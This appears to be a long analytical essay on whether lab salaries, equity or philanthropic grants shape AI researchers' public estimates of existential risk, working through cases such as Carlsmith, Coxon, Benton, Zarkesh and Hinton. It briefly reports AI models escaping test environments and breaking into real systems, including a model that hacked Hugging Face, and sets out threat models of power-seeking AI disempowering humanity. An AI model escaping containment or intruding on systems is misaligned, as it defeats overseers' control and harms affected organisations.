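Joe Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic has an unusually good baseline, because he had published a detailed estimate of the risk more than four years earlier. In a May 2023 essay, he also recalled his reaction to first hearing about AI risk in 2013, before he worked in the field. When somebody at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, told him about it, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He worked at the institute in 2017 and 2018 and joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019.

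In April 2021, Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and called the figure "highly-unstable" and subjective. It covers catastrophes in which misaligned AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity. The figure is the product of six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. *AI Probability Trees*, a summary of the argument, lists them:

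- People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act by 2070: 65%.
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than systems that only seem aligned: 40%.
- Some misaligned systems do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40%.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He later explained that, given a 65% chance of anyone building machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion, the old figure implied a risk of only about 8% once those machines existed. He didn't expect to feel 92% confident of survival then.

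A philanthropic funder employed him throughout this documented rise, so Anthropic's money can't have caused it. He had laughed at the idea before he worked for organisations that took it seriously, which someone could cite as evidence that philanthropy rewards alarm. But he had also read the main arguments in between, AI had improved, and he gave a specific reason for the revision. He had the same employer when he published 5% and when he published more than 10%, so a new grant or job cannot explain the revision, though years among worried colleagues might.

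Carlsmith (2025) announced his move on 3 November in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's future. That figure is too vague to show whether he had changed his mind since 2022. His older estimate also ended in 2070 and concerned misaligned AI, while the newer one has no end date and could include other ways for AI to destroy humanity's future.

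The announcement's other claims are more useful. Carlsmith wrote that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that its benefits did not justify the present risk. He had the impression that he was much more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee or leader. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he wanted to be, and he did not think the case for working there depended on it.

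Carlsmith had already accepted the job when he published the post, and he had shown it to the communications staff of both organisations. If he had begun to justify his choice, we would expect that to show in his favourable judgement of Anthropic. To test that, we would need his opinion of the company from before he considered working there. He also made harsh claims that are harder to explain as flattery, such as that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction or disempowerment.

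### What Carlsmith has said since joining

Some of Carlsmith's publications after the move are less informative than their dates suggest. *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* is from a December 2025 talk, but he explains in it that the main content came from an essay he had written before joining Anthropic. A study that coded the talk as a view formed at the lab would be wrong. He is also a lead author of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. Because it is a company document with many contributors, it can't show what he alone believes.

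*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), a personal statement published on 19 March 2026, examines whether and how to slow AI down. The table lists it alongside the announcement from four months earlier.

| Subject | On joining, November 2025 | As an employee, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | "Double-digit" | No new overall figure, but alignment may well be hard |
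| Rules for labs | He might push harder for regulation than Anthropic does | A neutral party should have to certify safety before a company proceeds |
| Slowdown by one lab | Anthropic should not shut down now, but may one day need to leave the race | One cautious company can act alone, but rivals would still pose the risk |
| Slowdown by everyone | Supports the right kind | Supports serious efforts, with more detail on how they could do harm |

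The March essay discusses the costs of a slowdown at length. Carlsmith worries that enforcing one worldwide could concentrate power dangerously, and that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. His announcement had already mentioned concentrated power as a danger, and readers would expect a long essay on slowdowns to discuss their drawbacks, so these worries may not reflect the lab's influence. A critic might still suspect that they do, since a company that sells AI benefits when people take such costs seriously.

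He also disagreed with his employer's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay describes Amodei's 2024 proposal for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits. Carlsmith counts restraint through AI-powered military dominance among his central concerns, even if the dominant coalition is democratic. An employee who was simply adopting the leadership's opinions would probably not have written this.

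The essay gives a 50% chance of extinction if one country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, but these numbers only illustrate a game theory argument. A careless coder could mistake them for Carlsmith's own estimates. He does commit to a rough threshold for delay. In an idealised world, he thinks another year would be justified if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether the aim was to protect civilisation's future or the lives of people alive now. Readers could check a later essay for changes in that threshold even if he never gives another overall probability.

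The comparison shows little movement toward reassurance in Carlsmith's first four months at Anthropic. Four months is too short to rule out the slow influence of colleagues, and he wrote the essay well before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. If either of the usual accusations were right, we would expect him to become calmer after exchanging a philanthropic salary for a lab's, so his largely unchanged view is mild evidence against a quick effect of either kind.

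Carlsmith's former teammates would make a natural comparison group, but they have changed jobs too. Tom Davidson went to Forethought, a research nonprofit, in early 2025, and Lukas Finnveden joined Redwood Research that summer. Neither works for a frontier lab, so their later claims could still help show how views changed among people with Carlsmith's background who didn't join one.

### When learning becomes evidence of bias

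Carlsmith expected his new surroundings to affect his opinions, and planned to stay in contact with people who disagreed with his colleagues. But he would not commit to "learning nothing that moves my worldview closer to that of other staff". He did not think he had strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions in advance.

His 2023 essay contains a more general version of this argument. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will have more data. His earlier self should therefore treat his reaction to seeing advanced AI up close as evidence, whether it makes him more afraid or less. He makes an exception for known biases. Someone with a phobia of flying should not think a crash is more likely because they know they will panic on board. The dispute about lab employees is largely about whether working at a lab mainly gives them better data or mainly biases them, as the phobia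 does. Carlsmith acknowledged that his salary and shares could distort his judgement, so his argument holds only if that risk is small compared with what he would learn.

The essay also sets out the rule that a rational person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Otherwise they already expect their estimate to be wrong in a known direction and should adjust it now. For example, someone at 5% cannot consistently think they are more than 50% likely to be at 10% or higher later, because those cases alone would bring the average above 5%. In general, the chance that an estimate will grow *x*-fold can't exceed 1/*x*.

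The direction of a change can still be predictable. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is going down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will soon pass a sign. They will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, but this is balanced by the 20% chance that they will see one and lower it to zero.

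The same reasoning applies to joining a lab. Suppose that 100 researchers who put the risk at 20% join labs at different times. Each has an 80% chance of seeing things that lower the estimate to 15%, and a 20% chance of seeing things that raise it to 40%. The average remains 20%, but about 80 of them lower their estimates, even though none is biased. If the other 20 resign in alarm, a survey of the remaining staff would find an average of 15%, and a reader could mistake the drop for an effect of salary.

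Log-odds are misleading here because their average falls by 0.08 in this example even though the average probability has not changed. If half the researchers had moved to 5% and half to 35%, the fall would have been 0.40. Private information can therefore make lab recruits look less worried on that scale when they have only learned more than the stayers did. Studies that test for bias this way should average the probabilities instead.

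Even then, the rule is almost useless for judging one person. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% could consistently expect an 88% chance of later putting it at 10%, as long as they also expect a 12% chance of putting it at about 93%. A large group is more informative, but only if its members learned different things. If 30 employees read the same reassuring test result, they may all become calmer for the same good reason.

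Better evidence would come from changes of view that are hard to explain by private information. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he wrote that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone. That is mainly a moral judgement, which test results could do little to refute. If he abandoned it after a year there but still put the risk at 10% or more, influence would be a more likely explanation than learning. It would also be suspicious if a joiner excused conduct at the new employer that they still condemned at its rivals, or accepted reassuring results immediately but found fault with alarming ones.

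The six-step estimate offers another way to check whether a researcher's change of view is justified. A lab's private tests could show that alignment is easier than outsiders think. If that reduced the third probability from 40% to 20%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%, and outsiders could ask to see the tests. Private test results would be a much weaker reason to change the last probability, which mostly concerns whether losing control forever would be a catastrophe. Someone who became more alarmed after joining a grant-funded nonprofit should likewise have to show which step changed and why.

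### Founders who left because of safety

Founders need separate treatment because they choose the company's purpose. An employee may gradually adopt the views common at a company, but a founder sets those views at the start. The founding date is also a poor place to look for the influence of money, because the founder's beliefs usually form earlier and most of the money arrives later, when the company has customers or sells shares.

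Anthropic is the clearest case of people founding a company because they were worried about AI. Former employees told Nolan that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders neglected safety and did not trust those leaders to control such a powerful technology. Some of the former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Amodei, so worry about AI may not fully explain why the founders left.

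Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013 and worked on safety at OpenAI in 2017. In January 2026, nearly five years after founding Anthropic, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which maps out the risks of powerful AI and how to defeat them (Amodei, 2026). Futurism quoted his statement that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He therefore expressed concern both before and after he founded Anthropic, but his earlier statements include no probability from which to measure a change.

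In the same essay, Amodei warns against "doomerism", by which he means both a belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He thought some of the least sensible voices had become prominent in 2023 and 2024. Taking the danger seriously while rejecting doomerism suits a company that sells itself as the careful developer, because customers and regulators have to believe that the danger is real and that a good company can manage it. But a sincere person who founded a safety-minded lab would probably hold the same views. To separate these explanations, a study could check whether Amodei became more critical of pessimists as Anthropic's revenue grew, compared with people who had similar views in 2021 and did not found a company. Paul Christiano, who started a nonprofit instead, would be one candidate for the comparison, at least until he joined OpenAI's board.

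Nolan reported that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus is weaker evidence of the founders' beliefs than their essays are, because companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks, and a warning helps protect them if investors later sue.

### Founders who expected less danger or wanted faster progress

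Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, dismissed the danger from AI long before he had his own company. As chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and in October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea was "complete B.S." In November 2025, as he was preparing to leave Meta, he accused Anthropic of using dubious studies of AI hacking to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. He left at the end of that year to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds systems that learn how the physical world behaves instead of relying mainly on text. The company promises that its systems will be controllable and safe.

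His tone hardly changed, so his stake in the company did not create his scepticism. But Meta also profited from AI, so he already had a financial interest when he made his 2023 statement. The later claims concern hacking, regulation and his own products, so comparing them with a claim about extinction can't show how much his view of that risk changed.

Mechanize is a better example of people giving up philanthropic support. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded it in April 2025 after working at Epoch AI, a research group that relied heavily on Open Philanthropy grants. The company wants to automate all work, and it sells labs simulated tasks for training their models. Barnett had argued publicly against an indefinite pause in AI development in September 2023, while still at Epoch. In late 2025, the founders published an essay rejecting the argument that superintelligence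 would almost certainly kill everyone.

Barnett opposed a long pause before the company was founded, while he was working for an organisation whose main funder was worried about AI. This counts against the idea that depending on such a funder's grants leads everyone to express alarm. It doesn't show whether his opinion became stronger once he had a company to defend. To tell, we would need his answers to the same question from before and after the founding, but the 2023 essay was about pausing AI and the 2025 essay was about extinction.

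When they launched Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AI able to do everything people can was probably decades away. This forecast went against their most obvious commercial incentive, since investors might have preferred to hear that such AI was close. In a November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil still expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did. But a distant date would also suit the company by reducing the pressure for an immediate pause, so the forecast fits more than one motive.

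## Leaving a frontier lab

When a researcher resigns from a frontier lab and warns about AI, many people assume that the job had kept the researcher quiet. This suppression argument has three premises: the researcher already held the alarming view while employed, the job stopped them from stating it publicly, and leaving removed that pressure. If all three are true, people still at the lab may have similar fears, and outsiders should discount their public statements.

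Critics of philanthropic money could make the same argument. If someone left a grant-funded nonprofit and said publicly that its staff exaggerate the danger, these critics would say the grant had been silencing a sceptic. They would need the same three premises, which would not hold in some cases. Matthew Barnett, for example, publicly opposed a long pause while he was still at Epoch AI.

### Jacob Coxon

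Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned on 8 September. In his resignation post he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, he said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". In Booth's (2026) interview for TIME, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he spoke of "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong" but did not give a numerical probability.

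Some evidence suggests that Coxon held this view before he worked at either lab. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* profile, says that at school he came across *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls him a "long-time AGI doomer" who belonged to an organised ideological group before he took either job. Goertzel wanted to discredit the warning, but his accusation supports the first step of the suppression argument, because if Coxon was already very worried in 2023, his three years of public silence need an explanation.

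Other details suggest Coxon's alarm was recent. He noticed members of OpenAI's safety team leaving but was not alarmed at first, and he assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they had to. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Coxon said a late-August report on the episode by the evaluator METR gave him "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". He resigned about two weeks later.

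All of this comes from interviews he gave after resigning, when he already knew how things had turned out. Even one dated message from 2024 would be better evidence of what he believed then. His public record is unlikely to help much, since his X account had fewer than a hundred followers when he posted his resignation.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic kept him quiet. He raised his concerns with his bosses, and he told Booth that Anthropic's staff debated the risks openly. OpenAI was more guarded, he said, partly because leaks had made people reluctant to speak candidly. Before he left, he discussed his decision with many colleagues and mostly heard agreement about the danger, along with a fatalistic belief that the race would continue whatever they did. Such fatalism can keep people in their jobs, and perhaps keep them quiet, without any pressure from their employer.

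Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower and says he only repeated in public what researchers say in private. But many researchers had already said some of it in public. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports more than 1,100 signers, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both stayed at Anthropic, then endorsed much of Coxon's warning under their own names.

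A joint letter protects the people who sign it, and this one asked the government for help instead of accusing any employer. Hubinger, too, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, whereas Coxon called the company irresponsible. If working at Anthropic suppressed anything, it was probably criticism of the company rather than fear of extinction. Even so, Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the race would force it to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

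Leaving removed Coxon's financial interest in Anthropic, because employees must stay six months before any shares vest and he left after four. He kept his equity in OpenAI, however, and criticised both companies. If shares restrain criticism, he should have been gentler with OpenAI, but he was harsher. This is mild evidence against a strong effect of equity, at least on him. He had already chosen Anthropic over OpenAI partly because he thought Anthropic was more transparent about the risks, which could explain the difference in tone. Anyone who thinks alarm raises the value of AI companies would also argue that his warning helped his OpenAI shares.

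Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said. It doesn't show that he had been hiding his opinion until then, or that the opinion is correct.

His move in May is a useful comparison because he also left a frontier lab then, but gave no public warning. The suppression argument can explain his silence, since he went straight to another lab and still had an employer in the industry to please. But a simpler explanation is that the Hugging Face attack had not yet happened.

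### Joe Benton and the colleagues who stayed

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and posted a warning on X. Benton gave a longer account on 11 September in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Benton wrote that AI agents smarter than any living person might exist within a couple of years, that humanity may not survive the transition, and that many former colleagues at Anthropic were "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building".

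That supports the premise that leavers held their views while employed. But it counts against the premise that the job kept those views quiet, because Benton's examples of shared fear are public: Hubinger's estimate and a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If people can say this while running a lab or working at one, Benton did not have to resign to say it. The terrified colleagues whom Benton doesn't name are harder to classify, because they may be keeping quiet out of fear for their jobs or just to avoid arguing with strangers on X.

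Benton was about to join METR, an independent evaluator that becomes more important when the public distrusts the labs' own tests. Benton urged the public to demand more disclosure, stricter incident reporting and independent assessments, and may have chosen METR because of these opinions or emphasised them because of the new job. Despite the post's alarm, Benton thought that merely holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, and was optimistic that people could build the technical tools to do so.

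The date of the longer post is also a problem for a before-and-after comparison. Benton had planned to write about the decision at some point, but did so sooner because Coxon resigned. A study that used Benton's exit as its only reference date would therefore attribute the post to that exit, even though Coxon's resignation had prompted it.

The two cases are also linked in other ways. Coxon and Benton had been teammates at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Hubinger had managed Benton. During a walk in Berkeley, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier, encouraged Coxon to resign. Friends who discuss the same news and encourage each other to speak provide less evidence than the same number of strangers would.

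Anthropic's official account of incidents involving its models changed at about the same time. Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the company disclosed three incidents in July in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company first described these as failures of operations more than of alignment. In the week Coxon resigned, the company, having found a fourth incident, put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The gap between Anthropic's views and those of the people who left may therefore have narrowed because Anthropic changed its position.

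Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, viewed the incidents from outside the labs and read them differently from Coxon. He told Hall that they had "generally been security incidents" and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. His company sells security work, so his opinion deserves the same scrutiny as Benton's. Still, it shows that people can be free of a lab's influence without having left one, and that those who never worked at a lab can be calmer than those who quit.

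### Shaya Zarkesh and motivated reasoning

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026. Three months later, Zarkesh wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026): "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left." Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion because you want it to be true.

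According to the letter, Anthropic employees believe the company is more likely than its rivals to do good, so they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. This makes it easier to justify compromises on safety when caution would mean falling behind. Because that justification depends on distrusting rivals, employees also have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI and China. The letter adds that people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, and that their bias is hard to notice when everyone around them shares it.

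This is more direct evidence than a change in someone's risk estimate. Zarkesh had access to the reasoning itself and named self-justification, whereas anyone studying public claims has to infer why those claims changed.

However, the testimony does not fit the suppression argument very well. Zarkesh claims that the job made the opinion hard to reach, rather than that Zarkesh had a settled opinion and kept quiet about it. If so, an anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff would not uncover it either. The letter also does not fit the simple accusation that lab money makes people reassuring. The bias improved Zarkesh's opinion of Anthropic but worsened Zarkesh's opinion of its competitors, so it could make employees *more* alarmed about AI that other companies build. Zarkesh attributes the bias to altruism and company culture, and does not mention salary or shares as the cause.

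There are good reasons not to take the account at face value. People who change their minds often misremember what they used to think and why. Zarkesh left partly because of existing doubts, so leaving did not start the change. Zarkesh then had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, who have biases too. Someone who moves from one circle to another may feel that they now see clearly, whichever circle is right. Anyone who has quit also has a motive to conclude that quitting was justified. We should have the same doubts if a former grantee joined a lab and reported that the AI safety community had clouded their judgement.

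OpenAI's conduct could also explain some of the change. Zarkesh was impressed that OpenAI had published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and which labs usually keep private. An employee who had stayed at Anthropic might have thought better of OpenAI for the same reason.

Old messages could show whether Zarkesh remembers accurately. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, a decision the letter criticises. If Zarkesh defended the decision at the time with the arguments the letter now calls motivated, the testimony would be much stronger. If Zarkesh objected at the time, the job had not prevented Zarkesh from forming the criticism, and the question would again be why it stayed private.

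### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton's resignation from Google in 2023 is the best-known example of someone leaving to speak about the dangers of AI, though he had discussed them in public long before.

| Date | Position | Public claim |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | At Google | Told the *New Yorker* that he expected general AI no sooner than 2070, and that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones |
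| March 2023 | At Google | Told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity |
| May 2023 | Just left Google | Told the *New York Times* that he had thought such AI was decades away and no longer did |
| December 2024 | No longer at Google | Told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years |

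Hinton's explanation supports the idea that his job had restrained him. He wrote on X that he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google, though he added that Google had acted very responsibly. He was also 75 and wanted to retire.

But his most important change of mind, about how soon general AI might arrive, was public before he left, as was his doubt that people could control it. Leaving freed him to say more, and more often, without weighing the effect on Google. A study that recorded only whether he had ever expressed concern would find no effect of his exit. One that counted interviews would probably find a large effect, but the count would also reflect his having more free time.

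Lichtenberg dates the 10% to 20% estimate to Hinton's May 2023 resignation from Google, but Hinton gave it to the BBC more than a year and a half later, after several new generations of models. A study that copied Lichtenberg's date would make the estimate look like an immediate result of leaving Google.

The figure was also lower than Hinton's own estimate. In 2024 he said he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but usually quoted 10% to 20% to take account of people who thought it was lower. The gap between 20% and 50% is 1.39 in log-odds, nearly twice the fall of the invented researcher who went from 20% to 10%. Hinton no longer had an employer to protect, so respect for other experts' opinions can make public and private estimates differ at least as much as a job can.

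### Paul Christiano

Christiano said he left OpenAI in 2021 because he wanted to "work on more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment" and OpenAI was not the best place for that (Fortune, 2023). He did not leave in protest. In 2019, while still at OpenAI, he had published an essay describing ways humanity could lose control of the future to AI, though it did not estimate how likely they were.

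By May 2023 he was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Fortune quoted him as putting a 10% to 20% chance on an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. In the same article, he said the chance of doom might be up to 50-50 shortly after AI reaches human level. Taking 15% as the middle of the first range, the two figures differ by 1.73 in log-odds, but they cover different outcomes, so the gap is not a change of mind.

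Neither number is much evidence of whether leaving OpenAI changed the researcher's views. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the two years between the departure and these estimates, and the 2019 essay gives no probability to compare them with.

His later career is more informative. He joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 and OpenAI's board in September 2026. If OpenAI had restrained him before 2021, we would expect him to become more guarded on his return. Instead, he kept warning that humanity could permanently lose control to AI. This counts against the new post having a strong effect, though a board member does not depend on the company as an employee does. His worries were also well known when OpenAI appointed him, so it could hardly have expected him to stay quiet.

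### Criticism of the employer

Most of these people had expressed, or could have expressed, fear of AI while they worked at a lab. Leaving seems to have more effect on what they say about the lab itself. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, had already said on a podcast in 2023 that his probability of doom was between 10% and 90%. When he resigned in May 2024, he made a new criticism, that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Few employees could publish that about their own company and expect to stay comfortable there. But Leike soon joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and benefits when people consider OpenAI careless.

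Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years of safety work. In January 2025 he said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and called the race between labs a very risky gamble. He later co-founded a body that works on safety standards. Like METR, such a body has more to do if the public doubts that companies can check themselves, so his later criticism of labs could reflect either his freedom from OpenAI or the needs of his new organisation. His January statement came before that organisation existed, so it is better evidence of what he thought when he left. Showing suppression would still require evidence that he held the same view of the race while at OpenAI and felt unable to publish it.

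### People who leave quietly

Public resignations are very unrepresentative of departures in general. Journalists seldom report on researchers who leave for more money, to move home, or after concluding that the lab is handling the danger well.

Suppose 100 people leave a lab. Twenty have become more alarmed about AI risk, twenty have become calmer, and sixty have not changed their minds. Half of the alarmed group publish a statement about AI risk, compared with one in twenty of everyone else. That makes ten statements from the alarmed group, one from the calmer group and three from those whose views did not change. Someone who read all 14 would conclude that most people who leave have become more alarmed, although just as many became calmer.

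Attention distorts the sample further. Of the three resignation posts Lichtenberg compared, Leike's drew 6.1 million views, one by Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in February 2026 drew about 1 million, and Coxon's drew more than 100 million. Coxon's post accounts for over 90% of the views, though his argument was not obviously different. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had prepared the audience by September. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. This can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones, so the popularity of Coxon's post is not evidence of whether he was right.

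Even in the well-known resignations, some people said reassuring things about the lab they were leaving. Lichtenberg counts Ilya Sutskever's exit from OpenAI in May 2024 as safety-motivated because it followed disputes about safety. But Sutskever wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build general AI that was safe and beneficial. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment, and said that a lack of support for such work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Both men may have been sincere, or they may have been being polite. OpenAI was also still asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement when Sutskever left.

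Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" shows how easily a headline can misrepresent someone's views. News stories about AI have quoted the line ever since, but Gizmodo noted that the letter blamed a series of interconnected crises, not only AI or bioweapons. A coder who recorded the line as an estimate of AI risk would be guessing how much of the peril Sharma attributed to AI.

Silence can also be temporary. Adler spoke about two months after leaving, and Zarkesh after three. A study that ended in October 2026 would have counted Zarkesh as someone who left quietly.

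To count the people who say nothing, researchers would have to start with a list of everyone who left rather than a news search. They could build the list from online CVs, as Lucca and colleagues did for bank regulators, and from the names on the labs' published papers. They would then search for each person's claims in the same places and over the same number of months. Anthropic might be a good place to start because, as Zarkesh remarked, few people leave it, so the list would be short. The study should also include people who leave grant-funded nonprofits, because some of them may stop worrying about AI and, like contented former lab employees, have little reason to announce it.

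### Exits that people did not choose

Layoffs would provide better evidence than resignations. When a lab closes an office to save money, neither the employees' departure nor its timing depends on their views about AI risk. If they then become more alarmed than similar colleagues in an office that stayed open, growing fear can't have caused them to leave. Laid-off staff who become no more alarmed would be equally informative, but a collection of resignation letters leaves them out.

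Individual firings are less useful, because an employer may fire someone for their views. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said that his memo criticising the company's security had also counted against him. If so, his opinions helped to cause his exit, as they would in a resignation. Layoffs can also mislead, because people who lose a job may be angry and severance agreements may restrict what they can say.

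Departures that followed OpenAI's breakup of two safety teams in 2024 fall somewhere between layoffs and resignations. The company disbanded the Superalignment team in May, after Sutskever and Leike left, and the AGI Readiness team in October, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Ordinary members did not choose when their teams ended, but many could stay at the company in other roles. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, chose to leave. Futurism reported that Brundage's exit and the end of the team prompted her decision, and that the changes of the previous year had unsettled her.

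A study could avoid this problem by comparing everyone who was on a disbanded team, whether or not they left the lab, with all similar safety researchers whose teams survived. Suppose that 60% of the disbanded team leave within a year, compared with 20% of the others, and that the disbanded team's average stated risk estimate rises by 0.2 log-odds more than the others'. The disbanding caused an extra 40% of the team to leave. If it affected stated estimates only by making people leave, the effect of an exit is 0.2 divided by 0.4, or 0.5 log-odds. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate.

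The condition is hard to believe here. When a company closes a team that was preparing for dangerous AI, employees may reasonably conclude that it takes the danger less seriously, and they can become more worried without leaving. If that reaction accounts for half of the 0.2, the effect of an exit falls to 0.25. The researchers who stayed at OpenAI would help to measure the reaction if they felt free to say what they thought of the closure.

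## When equity or grants change and the employer does not

The value of a researcher's shares or grants can change while the researcher stays in the same job. If the price of an employee's shares doubles, the employee still has the same colleagues and contract and sees the same test results. A nonprofit researcher whose grant falls through may also keep the same job for months. If their risk claims then change more than those of similar people, money is a likelier explanation than it would be after a job change. Even a layoff, which the researcher does not choose, takes away colleagues and access to unreleased models along with pay.

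These changes don't fully separate the effect of money from the effect of the workplace. Everyone at a lab owns shares in the same company, so a rise in the share price could make some employees less worried about AI risk, and they could persuade colleagues who own very little. Losing a grant can also change a researcher's duties, for example by adding months of writing applications.

### Vesting and restrictions on selling shares

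Vesting, the point at which promised shares become the employee's own, helps to separate two motives for protecting a lab, the fear of losing shares by being fired and the hope that the shares will gain value. Suppose an employee will receive 1,600 shares worth $83 each, a quarter of them at the end of each year. If fired the day before the first anniversary, the employee would lose all of them, worth $132,800. A day later, the employee would lose only 1,200, worth $99,600. But if the employee stays, a $10 fall in the share price costs $16,000 on either day. Vesting therefore reduces how much the employee would lose by displeasing the employer and being fired, without reducing the employee's interest in the lab's success.

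An employee who starts criticising the lab just after a vesting date had probably kept quiet for fear of losing the job. One who waits until after selling their shares was more likely protecting the share price. Outsiders rarely see individual vesting schedules, but they can estimate an Anthropic employee's first vesting date from their start date, because nothing vests there in the first six months. They would also need to include people who stay after vesting, because employees who already plan to leave and criticise the lab have a good reason to wait for their shares.

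Vesting is hard to use as a natural experiment because employees know the dates from the day they accept the job. An employee whose shares vest next month has almost as much reason to protect the shares' value now as after they vest, so the employee's claims about AI risk might not change on the vesting date, even if the shares have influenced those claims for years.

The same applies to lock-ups, which stop employees and early investors from selling for a time after a company lists on the stock market. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that a filing on 10 November set out the first release dates. Staff, former staff and others could sell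 up to 316 million shares on the first trading day, capped at 10% of that group's restricted holdings. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further releases on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, with more after the company reports its annual results. Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

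| Event | What changes for the employee | When the employee could foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vesting | Leaving costs less | On accepting the job |
| End of a lock-up | Shares can become cash | When the company publishes the dates |
| Listing | Shares get a public price | Months ahead, though not the price |
| Jump or fall in the share price | Paper wealth | Usually not at all |

An event that employees foresee can still have an effect when it happens. An employee with $2 million in shares but no savings may not feel free to offend anyone until they have some of the money in cash. If the employee's claims about AI risk changed when a lock-up ended, that would suggest access to cash mattered, because their expected wealth would hardly have changed.

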